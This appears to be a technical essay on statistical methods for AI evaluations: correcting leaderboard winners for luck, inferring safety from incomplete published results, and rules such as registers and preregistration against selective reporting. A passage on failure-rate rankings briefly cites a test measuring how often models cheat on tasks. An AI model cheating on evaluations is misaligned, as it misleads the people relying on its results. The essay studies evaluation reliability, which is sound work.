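A fixed panel of developers also has a drawback, because it leaves out newcomers. If the Transparency Index had kept only its nine returning developers, readers would have learned that those companies' average fell by 6 points, but not that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index can cover both groups by publishing one average for the returning developers and another for every developer on the market that year.

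## Correcting scores and rankings for chance winners

Running the same test on every model makes a comparison fairer, but the model that comes first has probably still been lucky. Suppose two models would solve 50.0% and 50.5% of all tasks of some kind, and both are tested on the same number of tasks, 500. Each model's score is correct on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this test 3,000 times and found that the winner scored 51.5% on average, while its true success rate averaged 50.3%. The weaker model won about 43% of the time.

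The winner's curse affects any ranking, even if each developer tests only one model. The top model has probably been lucky and the last one unlucky.

An ordinary error bar doesn't correct for this. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75.4% to 82.6%. That interval is right for a model chosen in advance, but the winner's interval tends to be centered too high because the winner has usually had good luck. With 20 equally good models and independent errors, the winner's 95% interval would miss its true score about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975^20) instead of 5%.

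Many scores have no error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the error bars on a single score and on the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. These formulas work well if the two models are chosen before seeing their scores, but they don't correct the upward bias in a model's score when it is chosen because it came first.

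### Resampling the tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate that advantage with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new samples from the existing data as if those data were the whole population. This one starts from a table with one row for each of the N tasks and one column for each model.

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, so the same task can come up twice. Keep every model's result on each drawn task.
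2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of this new ranking, and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N).

The result is an estimate of how many points luck added to the top score:

estimated luck = √(m/N) × average(winner's score on m tasks − same model's score on all N tasks)

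In step 3, the score on all N tasks stands in for the model's true ability, which is unknown. Keeping whole rows preserves the tendency of easy tasks to be easy for every model. The last factor corrects for a score on m tasks being noisier than the published one, since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

For a 500-task benchmark, Xu and colleagues set m to 268 (500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down), which makes the factor 0.73. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, resampled winners beat their own original scores by about 1.5 points on average. Multiplying this by 0.73 gives an estimated 1.1 points of luck in the first-place score. The same calculation for each lower position gives an adjustment for the whole ranking.

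Drawing all 500 tasks in each resample underestimates luck when models are nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good and one happens to be ahead on the actual test. In a resample of 500 tasks, the new noise is about as large as that accidental lead, so the leader wins more often than an equally good model should. The bootstrap partly counts the lead as a real difference. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger while the lead stays the same size, so the lead has less effect on which model wins.

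For two tied models with independent errors, the winner's average excess in a resample is proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), where d is the accidental lead and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two scores. Across all the leads that luck could produce, the method's estimate is, on average, 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true bias. That is 71% when m is all 500 tasks, 81% when m is 268 and 96% when m is 41.

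Very small resamples cause the opposite problem by hiding real differences. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models 10 points apart, luck added only 0.008 points to the winner's score. The method subtracted 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 points with 41, so both corrections were too large.

Xu and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing m with theoretical guarantees. Their default is cautious in that, on all 14 benchmarks they studied, it gave the smallest adjustment of the six settings they compared. On SWE-bench Verified, the first-place adjustment would be 1.9 points with m at 12 instead of 268.

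### How secure the leaders are

SWE-bench describes its Verified benchmark as 500 software problems that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. The leaderboard ranks whole systems, each a model plus the software around it. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The adjustments for the first two positions average 0.9 points, which lowers both scores to 78.3%.

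That is a small change, but new systems often break this leaderboard's record by small margins. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A lead of half a point is therefore weak evidence that the new system is better. The seven smaller increases weren't necessarily luck, though, because the 0.9 is an estimate for the leaders in 2026, not for each earlier record-holder.

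The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each system a rank interval containing the middle 80% of its positions across the resamples. For both leaders, the interval runs from first to sixth.

They then group systems into tiers by going down the leaderboard and adding each system to the current tier as long as the intervals of all its systems share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 systems, whose intervals all include sixth place. Systems in the same tier may differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to rank them reliably.

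The top tier's size of 13 systems depends on debatable choices. If the intervals contain 99% of positions instead of 80%, the tier grows to 29. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and if tasks from the same project tend to be easy or hard together, the tier shrinks to four. The first-place adjustment hardly changes in that case (1.16 points instead of 1.12), so the estimate of luck is more reliable than the size of the tier.

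Xu and colleagues don't present their intervals as confidence intervals that cover every rank at once. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build stricter intervals by testing each pair of models and counting how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If several models are truly tied, the interval must include every rank they share. In simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals. People who choose a model after seeing the ranking need even wider intervals. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) constructs such intervals, which hold for whichever models the reader picks.

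Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was more than one point on seven of them. On 12, more than one system shared the top tier. Five of the 14 show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
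| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |

The two largest adjustments were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the luck in the top score takes about four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing this luck to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000. Publishing the tiers is much less work. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, similarly identifies the group of models that it cannot distinguish statistically from the leader.

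### Testing the correction

In one of two checks of their method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, found the leader on one half, and scored it again on the other. The leader's first score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction cut this to 0.73 points. These errors are larger than on a full benchmark because each half has fewer tasks. The correction increased the average error on Tau2 Telecom and the combined LiveBench test, which both had clear leaders and so had little luck to remove.

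Second, they simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true success rate. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before the correction and 0.21 points after it. They tried other corrections on the same simulated data:

| Correction | Average error in winner's score (points) | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
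| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bootstrap with all N tasks | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage toward the group | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The last column improves much less than the middle one because the correction removes the bias but not the ordinary noise. A corrected score can still easily be off by a point or two.

Held-out retesting is the simplest alternative. An evaluator picks the winner on one set of tasks and reports its score on a separate set. The new score is unbiased however many models or variants competed, even if nobody outside the company knows how many did. But splitting the tasks makes both steps less reliable. If an evaluator sets aside half of a 500-task benchmark for the retest, the standard error of a 79% score rises from 1.8 to 2.6 points. The evaluator is also more likely to pick the wrong winner,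 because the choice is based on fewer tasks.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses many splits to get more information from the same tasks. The method is for developers who have used benchmark questions to search for the best prompt or settings, and it requires a separate pool of questions that were not used in the search.

Shrinkage moves every score toward the group's average:

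corrected score = average + α × (score − average)

Here α is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, as in the earlier calculation of a winning variant's true quality. Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias in the simulation, probably because the leaderboard includes many weak systems, which widen the overall spread of scores and raise α even though the leaders are close to each other. If true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure) and the standard error were 1.8 points, α would be about 0.986, and a leader 30 points above the average would lose only about 0.4 points.

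Selective inference instead identifies which true scores are plausible given that this particular model won. It replaces the usual bell curve for the winner's score with one cut off at the runner-up's score, since a lower score would not have won. The result applies to the specific winner, which is what someone about to deploy that model needs. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) makes the same point about a drug that a company chose because it won a clinical trial.

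But if the runner-up is very close to the winner, the interval can become infinitely long. Hybrid versions limit its length, though *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that they still rely on normally distributed errors and a known or estimable covariance.

No correction is best in every situation. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments with two options. Splitting the data gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the options were nearly equal, but the uncorrected score did best when one was much better. They also found that the m-out-of-N bootstrap could correct too much or too little depending on m.

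### A ranking by failure rate

In a safety ranking, the model with the lowest failure rate usually wins, so the correction has to raise that rate. Suppose 20 models receive the same 500 harmful requests, and the best one gives a harmful answer to 4.0% of them. An evaluator repeatedly draws 268 of the requests and finds that the winner of each resample fails, on average, 1.5 points less often there than on all 500. Multiplying by 0.73, the square root of 268/500, adjusts for the smaller samples and gives 1.1 points, so the corrected failure rate is 5.1%. The last-place model's failure rate is probably too high, so the correction would lower it.

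An error of 1.1 points here means that the model fails over a quarter more often than its developer reported, though the same error would hardly matter for a coding score of 79%. If the developer had promised to release only models that fail less than 5% of the time, this model would qualify only on its uncorrected score.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a task. In Gray Swan's cheating test, the rows of the table should be the 25 scenarios, not the individual runs, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Treating every run as independent can badly understate the noise. *evalci* cites work showing that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for this repetition. With only 25 rows, luck could heavily influence a ranking, and the 0.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is too small to show which model cheats less.

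Resampling works poorly when failures are very rare. A model that never fails on 500 requests never fails in any resample either, so resampling doesn't correct its score for luck. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). If 20 models each had a true failure rate of 0.5% and independent errors, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of them got a perfect score. The usual standard error formula doesn't help either, because it gives zero for a perfect score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that such formulas usually make error bars much too small on small benchmarks, and recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

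### What resampling cannot see

The correction assumes a fixed pool of models that all appear in the table. If a company privately tests 20 variants and publishes the one with the lowest failure rate, only that variant has a column. The other 19 can't rank first in any resample, so the company gets the same correction as a competitor that tested one model once. The company could apply the method to all 20 variants before publishing, but outsiders cannot.

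Submitting the best of several runs and hiding the rest causes the same problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a company that submits its best of ten runs will overstate its score by about 2.3 points on average, by the best-of-N formula. Xu and colleagues caution that variation from generating new answers needs to be assessed separately.

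The method also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the situations the score is supposed to describe. If all 500 harmful requests are well-known jailbreaks, every resample will be too, and the corrected failure rate will be weak evidence about new ones. The table also leaves out behaviors that nobody tested and models without published results, so resampling can't account for them.

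## Drawing conclusions when results are missing

Any estimate of how safe AI models are in general depends on an assumption about the models without published results. Statisticians have several methods that make this assumption explicit. A stronger assumption gives a more precise estimate, but the estimate is wrong if the assumption is wrong.

### Weighting the published results

Inverse-probability weighting lets each published result stand in for similar models that have none. If 20% of the models in a group have published results, each of those results counts five times. The estimate is

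estimated average = Σ(Yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

where the sums cover only models with published results, Yᵢ is the unsafe-response rate of model i, and πᵢ is the probability that a model like it has a published result.

In the hypothetical population of 100 models, 80% of the safer half and 20% of the less safe half had published results. Each of the 40 published results of 10% gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 10 published results of 40% gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weights in each group add up to 50, so the weighted estimate is (50 × 10% + 50 × 40%) / 100 = 25%. This is the true average, whereas the unweighted average was 16%.

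Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because 10 results now carry half the weight. If only 2% of the less safe models had published results, a single model would represent all 50.

To use this method, a reader has to know which group every model belongs to, including models whose results are unpublished, and each group needs some published results. Within each group, publication also must not depend on the result. Suppose nothing on record distinguishes the two halves, and developers decide what to publish after seeing their results, releasing 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A reader knows only that 50 of the 100 models have published results, so every result gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is still 16%.

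The formula would work if the reader knew how likely developers were to publish each kind of result. But as Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) explain in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, the published data can't reveal these probabilities, because nobody sees the missing outcomes. Even if every model's failure rate is either 10% or 40%, all of these possibilities fit the 50 published results perfectly:

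| Chance of publishing a 10% result | Chance of publishing a 40% result | Average for all 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 100% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 100% | 17% | 28% |

Missing benchmark scores can be predicted from reported ones, but the predictions will be too favorable if developers tend to leave out the tests on which their models did unexpectedly badly. The common capability scale built by Ho and colleagues can make such predictions, which is useful because they had scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks.

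### Heckman's selection model

In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a method for cases in which the unseen result does affect whether it gets recorded. It uses one equation for publication and another for the outcome:

S = 1 if w·γ + u > 0, and otherwise S = 0

Y = f(x) + ε, which we see only if S = 1

In the first equation, w contains recorded facts that affect publication, γ contains their weights, and u represents everything else that affects publication. In the second, f(x) is the average unsafe-response rate of models with recorded characteristics x, and ε is the part of a model's rate that those characteristics don't explain. The method assumes that u and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If developers tend to withhold bad results, ρ is negative.

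The average published result is then

E[Y | S=1] = f(x) + ρσλ(w·γ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The term ρσλ is the bias, so subtracting it recovers f(x). λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is 1.40 when the chance of publication is 20%, 0.35 when it is 80%, and close to zero when publication is almost certain.

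To estimate ρσ reliably, we need an instrument, which is a variable that affects publication but not safety. Suppose an evaluator holds a lottery and offers free testing to half of all finished models. Models that win have an 80% chance of ending up with a published result, and the others have a 20% chance. Because the lottery is random, both groups have the same true average, which we will take to be 25%. If ρσ is −9 percentage points, the published averages will be:

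- 25 − 9 × 0.35 = 21.85% for the lottery winners
- 25 − 9 × 1.40 = 12.4% for the others

The groups are equally safe, so the 9.45-point gap must come from selection. Dividing the gap by the difference between the two values of λ (1.05) gives 9. Adding 9 × 0.35 to the winners' average gives the true average of 25%.

Suppose there was no lottery, and the two groups are large and small companies. The same gap of 9.45 points could mean that small companies hide more bad results, or that their models are safer. Without an instrument, we can tell these explanations apart only by the exact curve that λ follows under a normal distribution. Real data rarely match that distribution closely enough for this to be reliable.

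The independent researcher Gunner Howe measured how much the instrument matters in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*. Howe generated artificial data in which half of 2,000 outcomes were missing, then trained neural networks on the rest to predict outcomes and give 90% intervals. The table shows how often those intervals contained the true outcome in the regions with the most missing data, when ρ was 0.9:

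| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman, two-step version | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, both versions produced intervals that contained the truth close to the intended 90% of the time. The 84.7% that one version reached without an instrument is misleading. Its intervals contained the truth that often only because they had become very wide, and its predictions were still badly biased. It estimated ρ as 0.14 instead of 0.9.

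Howe also tried inverse-probability weighting with the exact probability of selection given the recorded variables. The resulting intervals contained the true value only 43.1% of the time, worse than with no correction. Weighting gives the most influence to cases that were unlikely to be observed, and in this simulation those cases had the most unusual outcomes.

Eight of the 13 attempts to fit Heckman's model to public benchmark tables failed. None of the 13 had an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself. They used the same information about an AI model's ability and the dataset to predict both reporting and the score. Nothing in the tables could distinguish a paper that omitted a bad score from one whose method would have scored well but was never tested.

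### Worst-case bounds

A more cautious approach is to assume nothing about the missing results except that they lie within the possible range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this method, which he first analyzed formally in 1989. The population average is

E[Y] = P(S=1) × E[Y|S=1] + P(S=0) × E[Y|S=0]

Only the last factor is unknown. If Y is a rate, that factor is between 0 and 1, so the average must lie between P(S=1) × E[Y|S=1] and the same number plus P(S=0). The bounds differ by P(S=0), the share of results that are missing.

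According to China Economic Review, 31 of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed had published safety results, so results were missing for 96.4% of them. Suppose 28 of the 31 had passed their tests. The reported pass rate could then be about 90%. But the pass rate for all 857 would be about 3% (28/857) if every other release would fail, and nearly 100% (854/857) if every other release would pass. Publishing more results would narrow this range only by reducing the share that are missing.

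Bounds are much more useful when few results are missing. In the image-recognition study *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a GPT model failed to answer one of 500 questions, so its accuracy was between 51.4% and 51.6%, depending on whether the missing answer would have been right.

They can also establish a trend if coverage is high enough. Suppose the average published failure rate falls from 20% one year to 5% the next. If 90% of models have results in both years, the true average was between 18% and 28% in the first year and between 4.5% and 14.5% in the second, so it must have fallen. With 80% coverage, the ranges are 16% to 36% and 4% to 24%, and the average could have risen. To be certain of an improvement this large, a reader needs results for about 87% of models in each year. (This ignores the ordinary noise in each test.)

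Sampling noise, meaning chance differences in who ends up in the sample, can matter more than missing answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict people's answers, calculated bounds for 270 comparisons in which some of the models' answers were missing. The bounds excluded zero difference in 256 comparisons, but in only 102 after also allowing for sampling noise. They covered only the 430 people in the analysis, not the 82 others whose profiles didn't qualify.

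Critics commonly object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that when the bounds are wide, researchers should admit that they can't draw a strong conclusion. He also thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible when researchers merely observe a population, as readers of system cards do.

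Adding a mild assumption can narrow the bounds. If the unpublished Chinese releases are no safer on average than the published ones, the pass rate is between 3% and 90%. That assumption would hold if companies mainly withhold bad results, but it might not if most of the unpublished releases are specialized models that could hardly do anything dangerous. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

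### Assuming a degree of selection

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. Let r be how many times more likely a passing model is to have a published result than a failing one. If 28 published results are passes and 3 are failures, each published failure represents r times as many models as each published pass, so the estimated pass rate for all releases is

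28 / (28 + 3r)

| r | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 16% |

The claim that most Chinese releases would pass therefore holds unless passing models are more than about nine times as likely as failing ones to have published results. This threshold is more informative than a range from 3% to nearly 100%, because people can argue about whether a ratio of nine is plausible. But with only three published failures, chance alone could change the threshold a lot. With six failures and 25 passes, it would be about four.

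*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) applies the same idea to private testing. One leaderboard claim could withstand up to eight hidden variants if the correlation between variants was at least 0.56. With 27 variants, the number *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed to Meta, the claim could hold only if the correlation were higher.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how selection affects rankings by hiding scores they already had. They took a nearly complete table of results for 30 older models on 143 tasks from BIG-bench, a large capability benchmark, and kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the scores. The chance of keeping a score was proportional to exp(βz), where z is the number of standard deviations the score was above the task's average. With β = 0, they kept scores at random. With β = 2, a score one standard deviation above average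 had about 55 times the weight of one equally far below. A β of −2 favored low scores to the same degree.

They repeated each setting with three random draws and two ranking methods, for 90 fits in total. Then they checked how well each ranking matched the models' order on 25 tasks they had set aside, and how many places models had moved from the ranking based on all the scores. These are the results for their own method, which gives less weight to benchmarks that resemble each other:

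| Scores kept | Selection | Correlation with the tasks set aside | Average places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Random | 0.174 | 3.7 |
| 25% | Favors high scores (β = 2) | 0.112 | 5.0 |
| 25% | Favors low scores (β = −2) | 0.074 | 6.6 |
| 75% | Random | 0.206 | 1.3 |
| 75% | Favors high scores (β = 2) | 0.148 | 3.4 |
| 75% | Favors low scores (β = −2) | 0.188 | 2.9 |

A random quarter of the scores predicted the other tasks slightly better than a three-quarters sample that favored high scores. Selection lowered the correlations about as much for the other ranking method, which weights benchmarks equally. But the correlations were low even without selection, and three draws per setting are too few for small differences to be meaningful.

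The experiment covers capability scores and an invented form of selection. Lin and Lin also collected 5,371 developer-reported scores, which fill only 10.3% of a table of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. They note that how developers chose which scores to report has not been identified, so nobody knows which row of the stress test is closest to reality.

Incident databases are even harder to analyze. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes worst-case bounds for them that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. But nobody knows that share, so analysts would have to assume a value.

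### Selection models from meta-analysis

Medical researchers and psychologists have long dealt with unpublished studies when they combine results in a meta-analysis. One of their tools is a selection model, which assumes that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value:

density of published results ∝ w(p) × density of all results

The weight w(p) might be 1 for statistically significant results and some unknown smaller number for the rest. If many published results fall just below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 and few fall just above it, the fitted model implies that researchers left some of the latter unpublished, and it counts the published ones above the threshold more heavily. The Copas model is more like Heckman's, with a correlation between a study's result and its chance of publication.

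A related method, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies need large effects to be statistically significant. It fits a line or curve to the studies' effects and standard errors, then uses it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero.

Researchers have used these methods on several questions about AI:

- *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics, combined six selection models with PET-PEESE. It put the probability of publication bias at 27%.
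- *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used PET-PEESE to study how design choices affect language models' scores. It notes that nothing can be learned this way about designs that developers never trained or reported.
- *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to safety. One test found the lopsided pattern that publication bias can produce (p = 0.018), but a second method found no sign of missing studies. The researchers thought the first result probably reflected the small number of studies and the differences between them.

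No published study appears to apply a selection model to AI safety evaluation results. One obstacle is that these models need an effect size and a standard error for each result, and many safety results have no error bar. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making AI systems more efficient, had a similar problem. It had only counted which papers reported improvements, so it could not use the usual tests for small studies and instead compared papers from named journals and conferences with preprints.

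A second obstacle is that p = 0.05 probably has little influence on what an AI company publishes. A company is more likely to care whether a result looks bad or crosses a limit in its own safety policy. Researchers could look for a pile-up of published results just under such a limit, but a pile-up would be ambiguous. A company that finds a 6% failure rate when its limit is 5% may hide the result or train the model further until it passes, and the published results could look the same either way.

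### Variables that could make a correction credible

A good instrument has to affect which results become public but be unrelated to how safe the models are. Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments for benchmark tables. Page limits would not help much with system cards, which developers can make as long as they like.

Release dates are more promising. A developer can't report a launch-day score on a test that doesn't exist yet, so models released just before a new test will have fewer launch-day scores than models released just after it. But models also change over time, so comparing 2024 models with 2026 models would mix the effects of selection and progress. Comparing models released within a few weeks of the test would be more credible, although there may be very few of them. Legal thresholds have a similar weakness, because few models fall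 just above or below 10^26 operations. A developer might also stay under the limit to avoid reporting.

An evaluator's workload could also serve as an instrument. If METR skips a model because its staff are busy that month, the missing result has little to do with the model's behavior. The instrument fails if METR skips the model because it expects an uninteresting result, since the gap is then evidence about how the model behaves.

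Another option is to use a variable related to safety rather than to publication. Chen and colleagues study "shadow variables", which are measured for every case and are informative about the outcome. Once the true outcome is known, a shadow variable must not help predict whether that outcome is missing. In an experiment with customer-service conversations, the researchers used language models to estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts. These estimates narrowed the bounds on the average rating by about 89%.

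For AI safety, the shadow variable could be a cheap outside test of every model. Suppose such a test flags 55 of the 100 hypothetical models. Among those with published results, it flags 30% of the models that fail 10% of the time and 80% of those that fail 40% of the time. If the same percentages apply to the unpublished models, and n is the total number of less safe models, then

0.3 × (100 − n) + 0.8 × n = 55

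which gives n = 50 and an average failure rate of 25%. The cheap test doesn't need to be accurate, but its errors must not depend on whether the developer published. They might if developers who publish their results also train their models to pass well-known outside tests. And if failure rates can take more than two values, a test that only flags models or clears them will usually narrow the bounds without giving an exact answer.

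Random assignment requires the fewest assumptions. An evaluator could list the 50 hypothetical models without published results, draw ten at random and test them. Their expected average is 34%, because 40 of the 50 are in the less safe group. Averaging this with the published half's 16% gives 25%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Testing all ten would remove the bias, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know why developers publish. If developers can refuse, any refusals leave a new gap in the results, and the random draw becomes an instrument like the lottery in the Heckman example. The evaluator should also draw only finished models, so that developers can't give the chosen ones extra safety training.

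## Rules that limit selective testing and reporting

To test a random sample of models, an evaluator needs a complete list to draw from and the right to test any model drawn. Most evaluators have neither, because developers decide which models outsiders hear about and when they can test them.

### Choosing models and versions

A government could require developers to register every finished model on a public list, including models they use only internally. An independent evaluator would test all frontier models on the list and a random sample of the rest. The law would have to define when a model counts as finished, for example when employees start using it for ordinary work. Otherwise, a developer could keep a badly behaved model off the list by calling it an experiment.

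Even a small random sample would help. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, so the pass rate for all 857 could be almost anything. If an evaluator had instead picked 31 of the 857 at random and tested all 31, the margin of error would have been at most about 18 percentage points. The estimate would still be imprecise, but it wouldn't depend on guessing why companies published what they did.

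Rules should also cover model updates, because a result for one version may not apply to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and automated checks would detect smaller changes.

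Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. DeepSeek, for instance, released a new version of its chat model about every two months. A cheaper rule would require a short set of tests after each update and the full set after major ones. Evaluators could also run unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts to check whether the public product behaves like the version the company submitted.

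### Choosing behaviors

A fixed core of tests stops developers from picking the behaviors on which their models look best. It also makes results comparable between companies and over time. Developers may train their models on the core, so evaluators also need tests that developers haven't seen.

In the earlier example, a model had ten bad habits, each appearing 20% of the time until the developer trained two of them down to 2%. Testing only those two gives an average of 2%, but the true average across all ten is 16.4%. If an evaluator instead draws two of the ten at random after training ends, the result will be 2%, 11% or 20%, depending on whether the draw includes both trained habits, one or neither. The expected result equals the true average, so the random draw removes the bias, but two habits are too few for a precise estimate.

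Comparing results on the core and hidden scenarios also shows how much a developer has trained toward the core. If a model misbehaves in 2% of core scenarios and 15% of equally tempting hidden ones, the 2% understates how often it misbehaves in general. Evaluators would have to check that the two sets are equally difficult by running both on models that were trained on neither.

Outsiders can't check the quality of hidden tests, and a developer whose servers run a test can record the questions, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. A random draw also can't include a behavior that nobody has written a test for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own metrics instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. That gives someone outside the company a chance to notice what is missing.

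### Registering tests in advance

Preregistration means recording a planned test before seeing any results, in a form the planner can't later alter. For a safety test, the record would include the exact model version, the questions, the number of runs, the main measure and the result that would change the company's decision. If a company registers ten tests and its system card reports eight, readers know that two are missing. They can also see whether the company reported fewer runs than it planned.

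Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit of academic papers. In their paper, they list the planned analyses they do not report, including one of the registered hypothesis tests, and explain that they changed the model used to read the papers. Readers could not have checked that list without the registration.

Medicine has much more experience with registers. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration in advance about trials they plan to use to get a drug approved. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the agency's assessment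 only 51% had.

Public registration may also have changed the results researchers report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Researchers who name their main outcome in advance can't easily switch to a more flattering one. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and later treatments may have had less room to improve on existing care.

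A register also needs enforcement. US law requires the results of many clinical trials to appear on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% of these trials had met the deadline.

Preregistration would be easier to evade in AI than in drug trials. A drug trial involves hospitals and patients and can take years, so a company would struggle to run one secretly before registering it. An AI developer could run a safety test in an afternoon, look at the result and then decide whether to register it. An outside evaluator could prevent this by keeping the questions private until the developer has registered the test.

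Developers also test models constantly during training, and a register of all these tests would be too long to read. The duty to register could cover the tests that a company's safety policy says it will use in release decisions. It shouldn't be limited to the tests a company cites publicly, because the company chooses those after seeing the results.

### What reporting standards would reveal

Several groups have proposed rules for reporting AI tests, but most of them improve the description of published results without revealing the unpublished ones.

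The proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are the exception. Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to Chatbot Arena:

1. Publish every submitted variant's score permanently, with no option to withdraw it.
2. Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per company.
3. Retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, such as the bottom 30% of each.
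4. Choose matchups that reduce uncertainty the most, instead of showing some companies' models far more often.
5. List every model removed from the leaderboard.

The first rule would reveal every private test on the leaderboard, but not the tests a company runs on its own computers. The second rule would reduce the benefit of private testing. If all variants are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, picking the best of 27 inflates the score by about 20 points on average, while picking the best of three inflates it by about 8.5. But a limit of three at a time would still let a company test 27 variants in nine batches of three. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues call for a limit per model launch, which would prevent this.

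Arena promised the fifth in 2025 but has not adopted the first.

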